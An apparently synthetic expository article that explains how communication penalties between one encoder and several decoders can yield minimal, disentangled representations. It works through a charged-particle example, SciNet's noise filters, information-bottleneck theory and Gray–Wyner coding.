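# Limited communication between agents with different goals as a source of minimal, interpretable encodings

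## One sender, several receivers and a limited channel

An encoder is a neural network that turns a large set of measurements into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is a network that uses the list to do a task. Most such systems pair one encoder with one decoder. Some researchers have asked what happens when one encoder serves several decoders, each with its own task, and every number passed between them incurs a penalty. They hope the penalty forces the encoder to produce a short description with separate parts that a person can understand, much as a physicist describes a particle by its mass, charge and velocity.

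*Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020; journal version, Poulsen Nautrup, 2022) uses the example of a charged particle with a mass, a charge and a colour. The encoder receives raw records of the particle's motion, one series of positions after another body has struck it and another as it moves near a reference charge. One decoder must predict what the particle does when it collides with an uncharged body, and another must predict the force that an electric field exerts on it. The collision depends on the mass, the force depends on the charge, and neither depends on the colour.

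Each number in the encoder's output is called a latent variable because nobody measures it directly. In game theory's version of this arrangement, the encoder is the sender and the decoders are the receivers. A decoder may also get a question, an extra input that specifies the case to solve, such as the speed of the body about to strike the particle. The encoder never gets the question. The support of a task is the set of underlying variables that the right answer depends on, which is only the mass for the collision and only the charge for the force. A message is sufficient for a decoder if it contains everything the decoder needs for its task. A bottleneck is any limit on what passes from encoder to decoder.

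All these networks learn by the same procedure, which adjusts their internal settings step by step to reduce a single number called the loss. In the particle case, the loss is the sum of the decoders' squared prediction errors plus a penalty for communication.

### Why an ordinary autoencoder mixes variables

An autoencoder has one decoder, whose only task is to rebuild the encoder's input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes the encoder as a function g and the decoder as a function f. Training looks for the pair that minimises the average of Δ(x, f(g(x))), where Δ measures how far the rebuilt copy is from the original x. With enough latent variables in g(x), the network can simply copy its input, so designers keep their number small. Michelucci compressed images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 grey values, into 16 latent variables, and the rebuilt digits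 were still mostly recognisable. With 8 latent variables, a 4 was rebuilt as a 9.

A narrow middle compresses, but it does not determine what any one of the 16 numbers stands for. This is easiest to see when both networks are linear, the case that Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. The encoder is then a matrix W₁, the decoder is a matrix W₂, and the loss depends only on their product W₂W₁. Replacing the encoder with AW₁ and the decoder with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves that product unchanged. An encoder that outputs mass and charge can therefore achieve exactly the same loss as one that outputs their sum and difference, so the loss does not favour either. Nonlinear networks have even more freedom, since any invertible function they can compute can take the place of A.

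Bao and colleagues broke the tie by putting a different penalty on each latent variable. They proved that the best solution then lines up with the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, though ordinary training gets there slowly. But those directions depend on the data set, so collecting particles with a wider range of charges can rotate the axes. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues raise roughly this objection, that a separation based on the statistics of the training data may only reflect how someone happened to collect them.

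A representation is disentangled if each latent variable tracks one underlying variable, up to order and rescaling. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on observations alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation without further assumptions. If two or more underlying variables are statistically independent, infinitely many invertible functions f leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every input (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

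Suppose that mass m and charge q, in standardised units, are independent and follow the same bell curve. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, (m+q)/√2 and (m−q)/√2, which are also independent and follow that same curve. A world built from sum and difference can therefore produce exactly the same observations as a world built from mass and charge. No algorithm can distinguish the two worlds from the observations alone, so its output must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. The underlying variables are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine them, even up to order and scale.

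The theorem leaves room for success in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the penalty brought this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no way to identify the good runs without the true labels. Two of the six methods, β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, limit the capacity of the bottleneck, so researchers had already tried a tight channel to a single decoder and found that it did not reliably produce disentangled encodings.

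Later work gets past the theorem by adding assumptions. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved identifiability without labels for smooth systems in which, roughly, each underlying variable moves the observations at right angles to the others and all combinations of values can occur. These conditions look like the explicit assumptions Locatello and colleagues asked for, although the paper presents its result as a challenge to the impossibility claim. Another route is partial supervision. According to *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), Locatello and co-authors later proved that pairs of observations that share some underlying variables can be enough.

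Using several decoders with different tasks is another way to supply information that the observations lack. Training them requires the correct answers for each task, so the theorem, which covers only unsupervised methods, does not rule this out. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by (x, y) or by distance and angle. Adding a receiver that needs only the distance from the centre spot would favour distance and angle, however the ball's positions are distributed.

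### What a price on communication does

The central claim is that limiting communication removes information that no decoder needs, which makes the code minimal. Where the decoders need different information, the limit also separates it, which makes the code disentangled. A simple count shows how this works for the particle.

| The encoder's latent variables | How many | Sent to the collision decoder | Sent to the force decoder | Total sent |
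|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass, charge, colour | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| mass + charge, mass − charge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| mass, charge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| scrambled mass, charge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Colour takes up a latent variable and helps no decoder, so a penalty on the number of latent variables removes it. That penalty is the same whether the code stores mass and charge separately or stores their sum and difference, because both codes use two variables and hold the same information. But a decoder that needs only the mass must receive both the sum and the difference to work it out. If one decoder needs only the mass and another only the charge, a penalty that counts each variable once for every decoder that receives it is 4 for the mixed code and 2 for the separated one.

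The separation disappears if communication carries no penalty or if the decoders need the same information. Without a penalty, the encoder can send everything to every decoder in any mixture. If both decoders need both mass and charge, every mixture incurs the same penalty of 4. Such mixing also occurs in real training runs. Poulsen Nautrup reports that in a simulation of two qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits), the network set aside three latent variables for the decoder that handled each single qubit, which is the right number, but those three held combinations of the qubit's three standard coordinates. The coordinates always go to the same decoders as a group, so separating them would not reduce the penalty.

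The encoded variables also need not match the textbook ones. If the force decoder instead had to predict how far the particle deflects in a known field from a known starting velocity, it would need only the ratio of charge to mass. The code that requires the least communication would then send the mass to one decoder and this ratio to the other, with no variable representing the charge alone.

### Minimal, disentangled, legible

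A latent variable is legible if a person can state what it means and check the statement. Minimality does not guarantee legibility, since the sum and difference of mass and charge are two variables, just as mass and charge are. Disentanglement does not guarantee it either, as the scrambled mass in the table shows. If the scale of masses were cut into a thousand strips and shuffled, the resulting number would still depend only on mass and would take no more communication to send, but nobody could read it. Training may well avoid the wildest scrambles, because the decoders would have to learn to undo them, but no term in the count rules them out.

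Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) make this argument formally in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. Their definition of disentanglement requires each latent variable to carry information about at most one underlying variable, but allows the map between the two to be arbitrarily complicated. They propose a stricter condition, which can be illustrated by a person who has a knob for each underlying variable and watches the latent variables respond. If the mass knob moves a latent variable that no other knob moves, and always moves it in the same direction, the person can transfer the name "mass" to that latent variable.

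That still assumes the person knows the name. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" is essential to a doctor and gibberish to a patient, and that most people judge an apple by its redness without understanding the biology of ripening. A latent variable that cleanly tracked that biology would mean nothing to them. Legibility depends on the reader, and neither a penalty on communication nor a difference between the decoders' tasks contains any information about the reader.

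Evidence on how much disentanglement helps in practice is mixed. In recommender systems, the reproducibility study *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found that disentanglement was correlated with interpretability. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied language models using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Most features responded to a single concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The features were disentangled by the usual correlational scores, but raising the top feature for one concept often changed several concepts in the model's output. A feature could therefore be correctly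 labelled "past tense" based on when it was active, yet change more than the tense when raised.

### Different goals and different limits

In the particle case, "different goals" means only that the decoders have different tasks. The encoder and the decoders minimise one joint loss, so good performance by the force decoder does not penalise the collision decoder, and good performance by either one lowers the loss that the encoder minimises. The claim about minimal and disentangled codes is about this case.

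"Different goals" can also mean conflicting interests, which need a separate theory. A dealer who knows what a gold nugget weighs gains if the buyer overestimates its weight. Such a sender has a reason to withhold the variable the receiver needs, or to report it vaguely. A short message from the encoder is a sign of efficiency, but the dealer may keep a message short to avoid revealing the weight.

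The channel can be narrow in several ways as well:

- Designers can cap or price the number of latent variables, although a single number of unlimited precision could in principle interleave the digits of two.
- They can add noise to the latent variables, so that a learned filter blocks a variable from a given decoder by drowning it.
- They can count bits, which measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities.
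- They can restrict the message to discrete symbols from a fixed stock, such as words or letters.

A theorem can prove that certain tasks determine the variables for any network that reaches the best possible loss, but it does not show that training will reach that loss. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true variables and can compare the latent variables with them, as Poulsen Nautrup did by plotting each one against known masses and charges. This makes simulation an easy test, because a scientist studying an unknown system does not know the true variables.

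In experiments on emergent communication, agents develop a signalling system during training because it helps them solve a task. These experiments can show whether a limited channel leads to minimal, interpretable messages when nobody has prescribed their form. Human vocabularies are codes that their speakers can read, and researchers can measure whether they balance brevity against accuracy, but nobody can rerun their history without the pressure to be brief. Language-model agents start out from human language, so if their messages are readable, the limit on the channel may have little to do with it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that a bottleneck could let a person read what a model knows. They can identify the conditions this would require, but experiments are needed to test whether those conditions hold.

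## How the cost of communication is defined and built into a network

Counting the numbers an encoder sends is easy when we already know that the collision depends on mass and the force on charge, but a method for discovering such variables has to work without that knowledge. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues first define the code they want by what it lets the decoders predict, then build a network whose loss approximates that definition.

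The method extends SciNet, an earlier network with a single decoder. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) describes how SciNet's decoder receives a question along with the latent variables, which should be statistically independent of one another and hold only the information needed to answer every question. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), independence within the collected data does not always lead to the most natural parameters. The newer method keeps the question but replaces the independence requirement with a limit on communication to several decoders.

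### A definition in three parts

The definition starts from a system with hidden parameters, such as a particle's mass and charge. A data-collection experiment on this system produces a long list of measurements, o, which the encoder receives. Each decoder must predict the outcome of its own evaluation experiment. That outcome depends on the hidden parameters and on a question. A representation E is a function that turns o into L real numbers. A sub-representation keeps some of these numbers unchanged and drops the rest.

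Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues call E operationally meaningful for a given set of evaluation experiments if it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficient:** for every evaluation experiment there is a function that takes E's output and the question and returns approximately the right answer, for all systems and all questions.
- **Minimal:** no other sufficient representation uses fewer numbers.
- **Efficiently communicable:** each evaluation experiment i has a sub-representation Eᵢ that is sufficient for it, and no other representation makes the sum Σ dim(Eᵢ) smaller, where dim(Eᵢ) is how many numbers Eᵢ keeps.

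Suppose one decoder needs the mass m, another needs the charge q and a third needs both. The first two conditions do not distinguish the code (m, q) from the code (m+q, m−q), but the third condition does. With (m, q), the decoders need a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 numbers. With (m+q, m−q), every decoder needs both numbers, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

| Code | Decoder needing m | Decoder needing q | Decoder needing both | Total for all three | Total without the q decoder |
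|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (m, q) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (m+q, m−q) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (m, m+q) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Without the decoder that needs only the charge, the code (m, q) has a cost of 1 + 2 = 3. The code (m, m+q) has the same cost, because the remaining decoder that needs the charge receives both numbers anyway and can subtract one from the other. The mass still gets its own latent variable, since mixing it into both numbers would raise the cost to 4. The charge is not guaranteed one, because the second number could be m+q, the product mq or any other quantity that gives q once m is known, all at the same cost.

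What counts as meaningful therefore depends on the list of experiments. In the preprint, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues justify preferring m and q by arguing that few, if any, meaningful questions depend only on m+q. That is a claim about the experiments physicists actually do. If a laboratory had several instruments that responded only to m+q, the same definition could favour a code that stored the sum.

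The second and third conditions can also conflict. If two decoders still need m and q respectively, but the third predicts a deflection that depends only on the ratio q/m, the code (m, q) requires sending 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 numbers in total. Efficient communication requires adding q/m to the code, which reduces the total to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. But minimality allows only two numbers in the code, so no code satisfies the definition as written. Training a network on a weighted sum of penalties will still produce a code, which depends on the penalty weights.

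### The network and its losses

The architecture follows the definition closely. The encoder outputs L numbers, and the designer makes L larger than the system is likely to need. A global filter, φ_E, passes some of these numbers on and blocks the rest for every decoder. Each decoder Dᵢ also has its own filter, φᵢ, which passes it some of the numbers that remain. The answer of decoder i is then

aᵢ = Dᵢ(φᵢ(φ_E(E(o))), questionᵢ).

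In the particle example, the global filter should block the colour, the collision decoder's filter the charge, and the force decoder's filter the mass.

All the parts learn together. Each training example contains the measurements from one system, a question for each decoder and the correct answers aᵢ*. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues add up three losses, each multiplied by a weight:

- The sufficiency loss, L_s = Σ(aᵢ − aᵢ*)², is the decoders' total squared error.
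- The minimality loss, L_m = dim(φ_E), is how many latent variables pass the global filter.
- The communication loss, L_c = Σ dim(φᵢ), counts each latent variable once for every decoder that receives it.

The designer could instead have treated L as an adjustable quantity, but a separate filter is easier to turn into something a network can learn. The sufficiency loss also relies on the assumption that two different systems never produce the same measurements. If the data came only from collisions with uncharged bodies, particles with equal masses and different charges would produce identical measurements, and no encoder could give the force decoder the information it needs.

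In the 2020 preprint, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues used only the prediction and communication terms, with no global filter or minimality loss, so a latent variable that no decoder received added nothing to the loss. In the example with the ratio, this loss is lower for the three-number code (m, q, q/m). In the 2022 version, the choice depends on the weights. If λ_m is the weight on L_m and λ_c is the weight on L_c, the penalty is 2λ_m + 4λ_c for the two-number code and 3λ_m + 3λ_c for the three-number code. The two-number code therefore has the lower penalty whenever λ_m is larger than λ_c. A person could read either code, but the number of variables in the description of the particle would partly depend on how someone set the weights.

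### Replacing the count with noise

L_m and L_c are whole numbers, so they are unsuitable for training. Training relies on calculating how the loss would change if each parameter changed very slightly, and such a change almost never lowers a count from 2 to 1. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues therefore replace the open-or-shut filter with one that adds noise.

For each latent variable j, the encoder outputs a value μⱼ. A decoder's filter stores one number for that variable, log σⱼ, where σⱼ is the size of the noise. This number is learned during training and is the same for every input. The decoder receives μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve, so the larger σⱼ is, the more the noise hides μⱼ. Because all the randomness is in ε, it is still possible during training to calculate how a small change in σⱼ would affect the prediction error.

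The penalty −Σ log σⱼ, which falls as the noise grows, then replaces the count in L_c, with one sum for each decoder. A similar term replaces L_m. Steude, Windmann and Niggemann (2021), in *Learning Physical Concepts in CPS* (cyber-physical systems, such as automated plants), rebuilt the method for a simulated system of three connected tanks. They describe the loss as maximising the noise while minimising the decoders' errors.

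The size of the noise matters only relative to the spread of the latent variable. Suppose the encoder multiplied a latent variable by 10 and the filter multiplied its noise by 10. The decoder could recover exactly as much as before, yet −log σ would fall by log 10, about 2.3, and repeating the step would lower the loss without end. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues prevent this by expressing σⱼ relative to the standard deviation of μⱼ over the training set.

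The loss could still fall forever if σ simply kept growing, since −log σ has no lower limit. A small calculation shows why this need not happen. Let one decoder report a single variable that has a spread of 1, and let λ be the weight on the noise penalty. The best linear decoder divides the number it receives by 1 + σ², which leaves an average squared error of σ²/(1 + σ²). The total is

loss = σ²/(1 + σ²) − λ log σ.

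With λ = 0.1, this curve has a local minimum at σ ≈ 0.24, where the loss is about 0.20 and the variable is transmitted with a little noise. As σ increases further, the loss rises to a local maximum at σ ≈ 4.2 and then falls without limit, because the term −λ log σ keeps decreasing while the error cannot exceed 1. The error would be 1 if the decoder ignored its input and always reported the average.

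However, the loss does not fall below its level in the valley until σ reaches about 3,000. At that point the decoder would have to ignore its input almost perfectly, because if it multiplied the input by even 0.001, the noise would add about 9 to the squared error. According to Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, the unbounded loss causes no trouble in practice because decoders can only approximately ignore a noisy latent variable, so beyond some point the added prediction error outweighs the gain from more noise.

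The same formula shows why the weights need tuning. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the valley disappears, and the filter blocks the variable even though the task depends on it. In general, the threshold is half the variance that the variable contributes to the answer, so a heavy penalty removes weak influences first. If λ is very small, the penalty for a mixed code is barely higher than for a separated one, which may be too little to make the variables separate.

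Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues say that finding the right representation generally takes several rounds of tuning. They look for the run that separates the most latent variables while keeping the prediction error low. A researcher can check both without knowing the true variables, because the filters' noise levels show which decoder receives what. This is an advantage over the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested, where good runs could not be identified without labels. However, the noise levels cannot distinguish the code (m, q) from (m, m+q) when no decoder needs the charge alone, because both codes then open exactly the same filters.

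Unlike the count it replaces, the noise penalty increases with precision, as communication measured in bits does. Halving σ adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the penalty. This removes most of the benefit of packing two variables into one number. Suppose a decoder needs each of two variables to about one part in 100. Sending them separately requires noise of about 0.01 on each, for a penalty of 2 × log 100 ≈ 9.2. Interleaving their digits in one number requires noise of about 0.0001, for a penalty of log 10,000, which is also about 9.2. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues mention such packing as a possible way to cheat in one of their simulations, where positions take only whole-number values, but report that it does not happen in practice when there are enough possible positions.

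### One shared code and a hidden question

Every decoder selects from the same list of latent variables. If the encoder could instead send each decoder a separate message, one decoder could receive the mass m, another the charge q, and a third that needed both could receive (m+q, m−q). The messages would still contain 4 variables in total, but the third message would not have to use the same variables as the first two.

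The difference matters more when tasks overlap without any decoder needing just one variable. If one decoder needs the particle's mass m and charge q, and another needs its mass and radius r, separate messages could send (m+q, m−q) to the first and (m+r, m−r) to the second, and no number would represent the mass alone. A shared code can serve both decoders with three numbers, (m, q, r), because both can use the same m. To use only three, the code has to give the mass its own latent variable, since the number that both decoders receive cannot depend on the charge or the radius.

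But both arrangements send four numbers in total, so the communication loss alone does not favour the shared mass. An encoder with four latent variables could store the two messages separately and let each decoder's filter select its own pair. In the preprint, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues say that agents should share common parameters without redundancy, but the two losses in that version do not enforce this if the encoder has spare latent variables. The minimality loss added in 2022 does enforce it, because it penalises the fourth variable.

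The filters must also stay the same for every particle and every question. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues argue that the theory determines which parameters a task requires, so the required set should not change from one data sample to the next. A changing filter would also provide a way around the penalty. If it passed the first latent variable for heavy particles and the second for light ones, the decoder could infer something about the mass from which variable was passed, and the count of numbers sent would not include that information. The stored values of log σ do not depend on the input, which rules this out.

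Hiding the question from the encoder prevents a different shortcut. Suppose a particle of mass m and charge q starts at rest, and a decoder must predict how far it moves in one second after a push of strength k in an electric field of strength F. In suitable units the distance is k/m + qF/(2m). If the encoder knew k and F, it could calculate the distance and send it as a single number, which the decoder would only have to copy. The latent variable would then describe the answer to one question instead of the particle. When the encoder does not know k and F, its message has to work for every combination of them, which takes two numbers, such as m and q.

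This works only if the questions vary. If k and F stayed the same throughout training, the distance would again be one number that the encoder could calculate from its measurements, and a single combination of mass and charge would be enough for the decoder. The designer therefore has to choose questions that require different information from the encoder, both within a task and between tasks.

Someone also has to supply the correct answers. Steude and colleagues could compute them in advance because their tanks were simulated. They asked, for example, how long a full tank would take to drain with all the valves open. They consider the need for questions and answers the method's main drawback, since operators can rarely run such experiments on real industrial systems.

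### Several encoders

The method extends to several encoders, each with its own measurements. One might take measurements of a collision and another of a particle moving through an external field, with the decoders needing both sets of data. The network joins the encoders' outputs into one list, and each decoder's filter selects from that list as before. If each part of a system has its own encoder and decoder, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues expect a decoder's filter to pass almost everything from the encoder for the same part and less from the others. One can then think of each encoder and decoder pair as a single agent that observes its own part of the system and receives from the other agents only what it needs to account for how the parts interact.

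Dividing the measurements between encoders restricts what each can observe, which can separate variables that the decoders' tasks do not separate. For example, two charged particles attract or repel each other with a force that depends on the product of their charges, q₁q₂. A single encoder that observes both particles can send this product as one number, and the communication loss favours this if no task requires either charge alone. Two encoders that each observe one particle cannot calculate the product, so each has to send its own charge. In the simulated experiments of Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, the single encoder stored the product and the pair stored the two charges. The pair's code requires more communication, because a decoder that predicts the interaction has to receive two numbers instead of one.

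## What a limit on bits settles and what it leaves open

The noise penalty in the filters behaves roughly like a count of bits. Information theory has a more general count that applies to any code and any kind of noise. We can use it to work out how much of the hoped-for result comes from limiting communication and how much from the particular way the filters limit it.

### Counting relevant bits

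The mutual information between two quantities measures how far learning one of them narrows down the other, on average. Suppose a particle's mass has eight equally likely values and its colour has four, with no connection between the two. A message that gives the mass carries 3 bits, because each bit halves the possibilities and three halvings take eight down to one. A message that gives both mass and colour carries 5 bits. In general, for an input X and a message Z,

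I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for their probabilities. If X and Z are independent, the result is zero.

The classical theory of lossy compression asks how few bits a message can use without exceeding a given level of distortion. Someone has to choose the measure of distortion, and that choice already determines which features of the signal matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced it with a second variable, Y, which the message must help to predict. For a speech recording, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the same sound would then need different codes. Their information bottleneck is the code that minimises

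I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

Here I(X;Z) is the number of bits the message carries about the input, I(Z;Y) is the number it carries about the target, and β is the weight on the second relative to the first. At β = 0 the best code gives every input the same message, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best code satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

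where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. An input therefore tends to get a message that leads to nearly the same predictions as the input itself. Two particles that differ only in colour lead to identical predictions about a collision, so the formula treats them identically. The colour drops out although nobody has marked it as irrelevant.

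Varying β traces a curve of the most bits about Y that any code can keep for each number of bits about X. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the curve as rising and concave, separating feasible codes from infeasible ones. If a decoder has to recover the eight-valued mass, the curve rises by one bit for each bit about X until it reaches 3 bits. It is flat after that, because two more bits about colour add no information about the mass.

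The corner of this curve is the minimal sufficient code. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a message as sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and as minimal if no other sufficient message has a smaller I(X;Z). Minimal here means the fewest bits, whereas in Poulsen Nautrup's definition it means the fewest numbers. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic (a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant and nothing else), which led Tishby and colleagues to use a trade-off instead.

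### A version that networks can train on

Mutual information is easy to compute for small discrete problems and for bell curves, but not for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can estimate from samples. Their decoder q(y|z) assigns a probability to each possible target. On average it cannot do better than the true probabilities p(y|z), so its score gives a lower bound:

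I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y).

E stands for an average over the data and the noise. H(Y), the uncertainty about the target before any message arrives, does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. For the other term they choose a reference distribution r(z), usually a standard bell curve, and use the upper bound

I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Training then minimises E[−log q(y|z)] + βE[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]. In this version β multiplies the cost, so a larger β means fewer bits.

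If the encoder outputs a value μⱼ for each latent variable and adds independent noise of size σⱼ, the divergence equals ½Σ(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1). This includes −log σⱼ, the filters' noise penalty. The σⱼ² term removes the unlimited reward for noise, and the μⱼ² term prevents the encoder from making the noise negligible by scaling up its output.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 256 latent variables. Its error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. Once β rose above about 0.01, the code carried less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rose sharply. The error was lowest at roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. These bit counts are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower, but they suggest that the most accurate networks' codes were not close to minimal.

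### Equal bits, different coordinates

A limit on I(X;Z) alone does not determine the content of the message. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves this with an input made of two independent coin tosses. One encoder reports the first toss and another reports the second, so both messages carry 1 bit about the input but share no information. The reward for predicting Y resolves this, since only the first message helps if Y depends only on the first toss. But the reward does not determine how the code represents the information it keeps.

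Suppose an invertible function f turns the message Z into f(Z). By the data processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about anything else, so f(Z) carries no more bits about X or Y than Z does. Since the inverse of f recovers Z from f(Z), Z also carries no more bits about them than f(Z) does, and both terms of the bottleneck stay the same. *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018), a study of the sense of smell, proves this directly for smooth functions by showing that the change of variables multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction inside the logarithm by the same factors, which cancel.

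The codes (m, q) and (m+q, m−q) therefore have the same score at every value of β, and so does a code that scrambles the mass. The limit doesn't fix the number of latent variables either, because a network could spread one number over ten of them without changing the bits. So a limit on bits can make a code minimal, but a preference for readable coordinates has to come from another source. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* likewise states that the bottleneck objective places no restriction on disentanglement.

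Trained networks do have such preferences, because they minimise approximations to the exact objective, and one of these approximations comes from the decoder. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) splits a decoder's avoidable error into the relevant information that the encoder's features leave out, the relevant information that compression then removes, and the mismatch between the decoder's probabilities and the best possible ones given the message. An invertible scramble of the message affects only the mismatch, so training avoids the scramble more strongly when the decoder's architecture makes it harder to undo.

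The scale used to record the data can matter too. Replacing a mass by its logarithm does not change the exact bottleneck, but *Learning Sparse Latent Representations with the Deep Copula Information Bottleneck* (2018) points out that the deep variational version lacks this invariance, so its trade-off curve can change with each such transformation.

### Independent noise picks out the axes

In Poulsen Nautrup's filters, the noise on each latent variable is independent of the noise on the others, which is a more specific restriction than a limit on bits. The following calculation of its effect is not from the cited papers. Suppose the mass m and the charge q are independent and follow standard bell curves, and the filter adds noise of size σ = 0.1 to every latent variable it lets through. A latent variable with a spread of 1 then carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) = ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits.

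Under the code (m, q), a decoder that needs only the mass receives one latent variable, which takes 3.3 bits. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes it store u = (m+q)/√2 and v = (m−q)/√2 instead. The decoder then has to receive both and compute (u+v)/√2, which gives the mass with noise of 0.1, as before. But the message now takes 6.7 bits, because it also carries 3.3 bits about the charge, which the decoder never uses. Giving u and v different amounts of noise does not help, because at a fixed accuracy for m, the extra precision on one adds more bits than the extra noise on the other saves.

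Smaller rotations cost less, as the table shows. It assumes the cheapest independent noise levels that keep the accuracy for m fixed.

| Rotation away from (m, q) | Bits needed to report m |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3.3 |
| 1° | 3.4 |
| 5° | 4.1 |
| 10° | 5.1 |
| 20° | 6.0 |
| 45° | 6.7 |

More than half of the saving comes in the last 10 degrees. A network that starts with an evenly mixed code saves only 0.6 bits by moving from 45 to 20 degrees, so the initial push towards separation may be weak.

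The preference disappears if the noise can be correlated. The filter can keep the independent noise of 0.1 on the rotated code and also draw one random number of size 10, which it adds to u and subtracts from v. When the decoder adds u and v, the large noise cancels and the mass comes through as accurately as before. In u − v the large noise doubles, leaving less than 0.01 bits about the charge. The total is again 3.3 bits. This works at any angle, so a filter with unrestricted noise could block the charge in any coordinates, and the network would gain no advantage from giving the mass its own latent variable.

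As with the count of latent variables, the tasks must also differ, because sending m and q to a decoder that needs both with equal accuracy takes 6.7 bits under either code.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found the same mechanism in networks with a single decoder. A variational autoencoder adds noise to its latent variables and is penalised for making them precise, much as in the variational bottleneck, but its task is to rebuild the input. Rotating the code leaves its idealised objective unchanged. In practice, designers give each latent variable independent noise, which breaks this symmetry. Rolínek and colleagues assume this choice is made mainly for computational convenience. They proved that, in every best solution to a simplified version of the training problem, small changes to different latent variables move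 the output in directions at right angles to one another.

They illustrate this with a linear decoder and a fixed budget of precision for two latent variables, x and y. Noise in x adds 50 times its variance to the squared error, and noise in y adds 3 times its variance. By making x precise and y noisy, the network can reduce the error to 24.5 units. After a 45-degree rotation, the two factors become 30.5 and 22.5. Neither variable is then unimportant enough to be left much noisier than the other, so the lowest possible error rises to 52.4.

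One version of their experiments permits correlated noise. On dSprites, a data set of simple drawn shapes, this change lowered the disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. On synthetic data made by embedding a square linearly in three dimensions, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71, which matched the plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that independent noise aligns the code with particular axes, although the dSprites score of 0.33 is far from that of a disentangled code.

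With one decoder, however, the axes follow the directions that affect the output most, which need not be the underlying variables. In the example above, rotating the axes about 5 degrees further from x and y would lower the error from 24.5 to about 23.2. Several decoders with their own filters change this, because each favours a latent variable that matches its task. If one decoder needs m and another needs m+q, storing those two quantities takes 6.7 bits in total, compared with 10 bits for the code (m, q), even though the two directions are not at right angles.

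### What two receivers share

Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner studied a related problem in 1974, in which one encoder sends different but possibly related data to two receivers. The encoder has one channel that reaches both receivers and a private channel to each. If these carry R₀, R₁ and R₂ bits, the transmit rate R₀ + R₁ + R₂ counts every bit once, while the receive rate 2R₀ + R₁ + R₂ counts the shared bits twice because both receivers get them.

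Suppose one decoder needs a particle's mass and charge, and another needs its mass and radius. The three quantities are independent, and each has eight equally likely values.

| On the shared channel | Transmit rate (bits) | Receive rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12 | 12 |
| mass | 9 | 12 |
| mass and charge | 9 | 15 |

The transmit and receive rates both reach their minimum only if the shared channel carries only the mass. In Poulsen Nautrup's network, the minimality loss corresponds to the transmit rate and the communication loss to the receive rate. With weights λ_m and λ_c, a variable sent to both decoders adds (λ_m + 2λ_c)/(λ_m + λ_c) times as much to the weighted loss as a variable sent to one decoder, and this ratio is always between 1 and 2.

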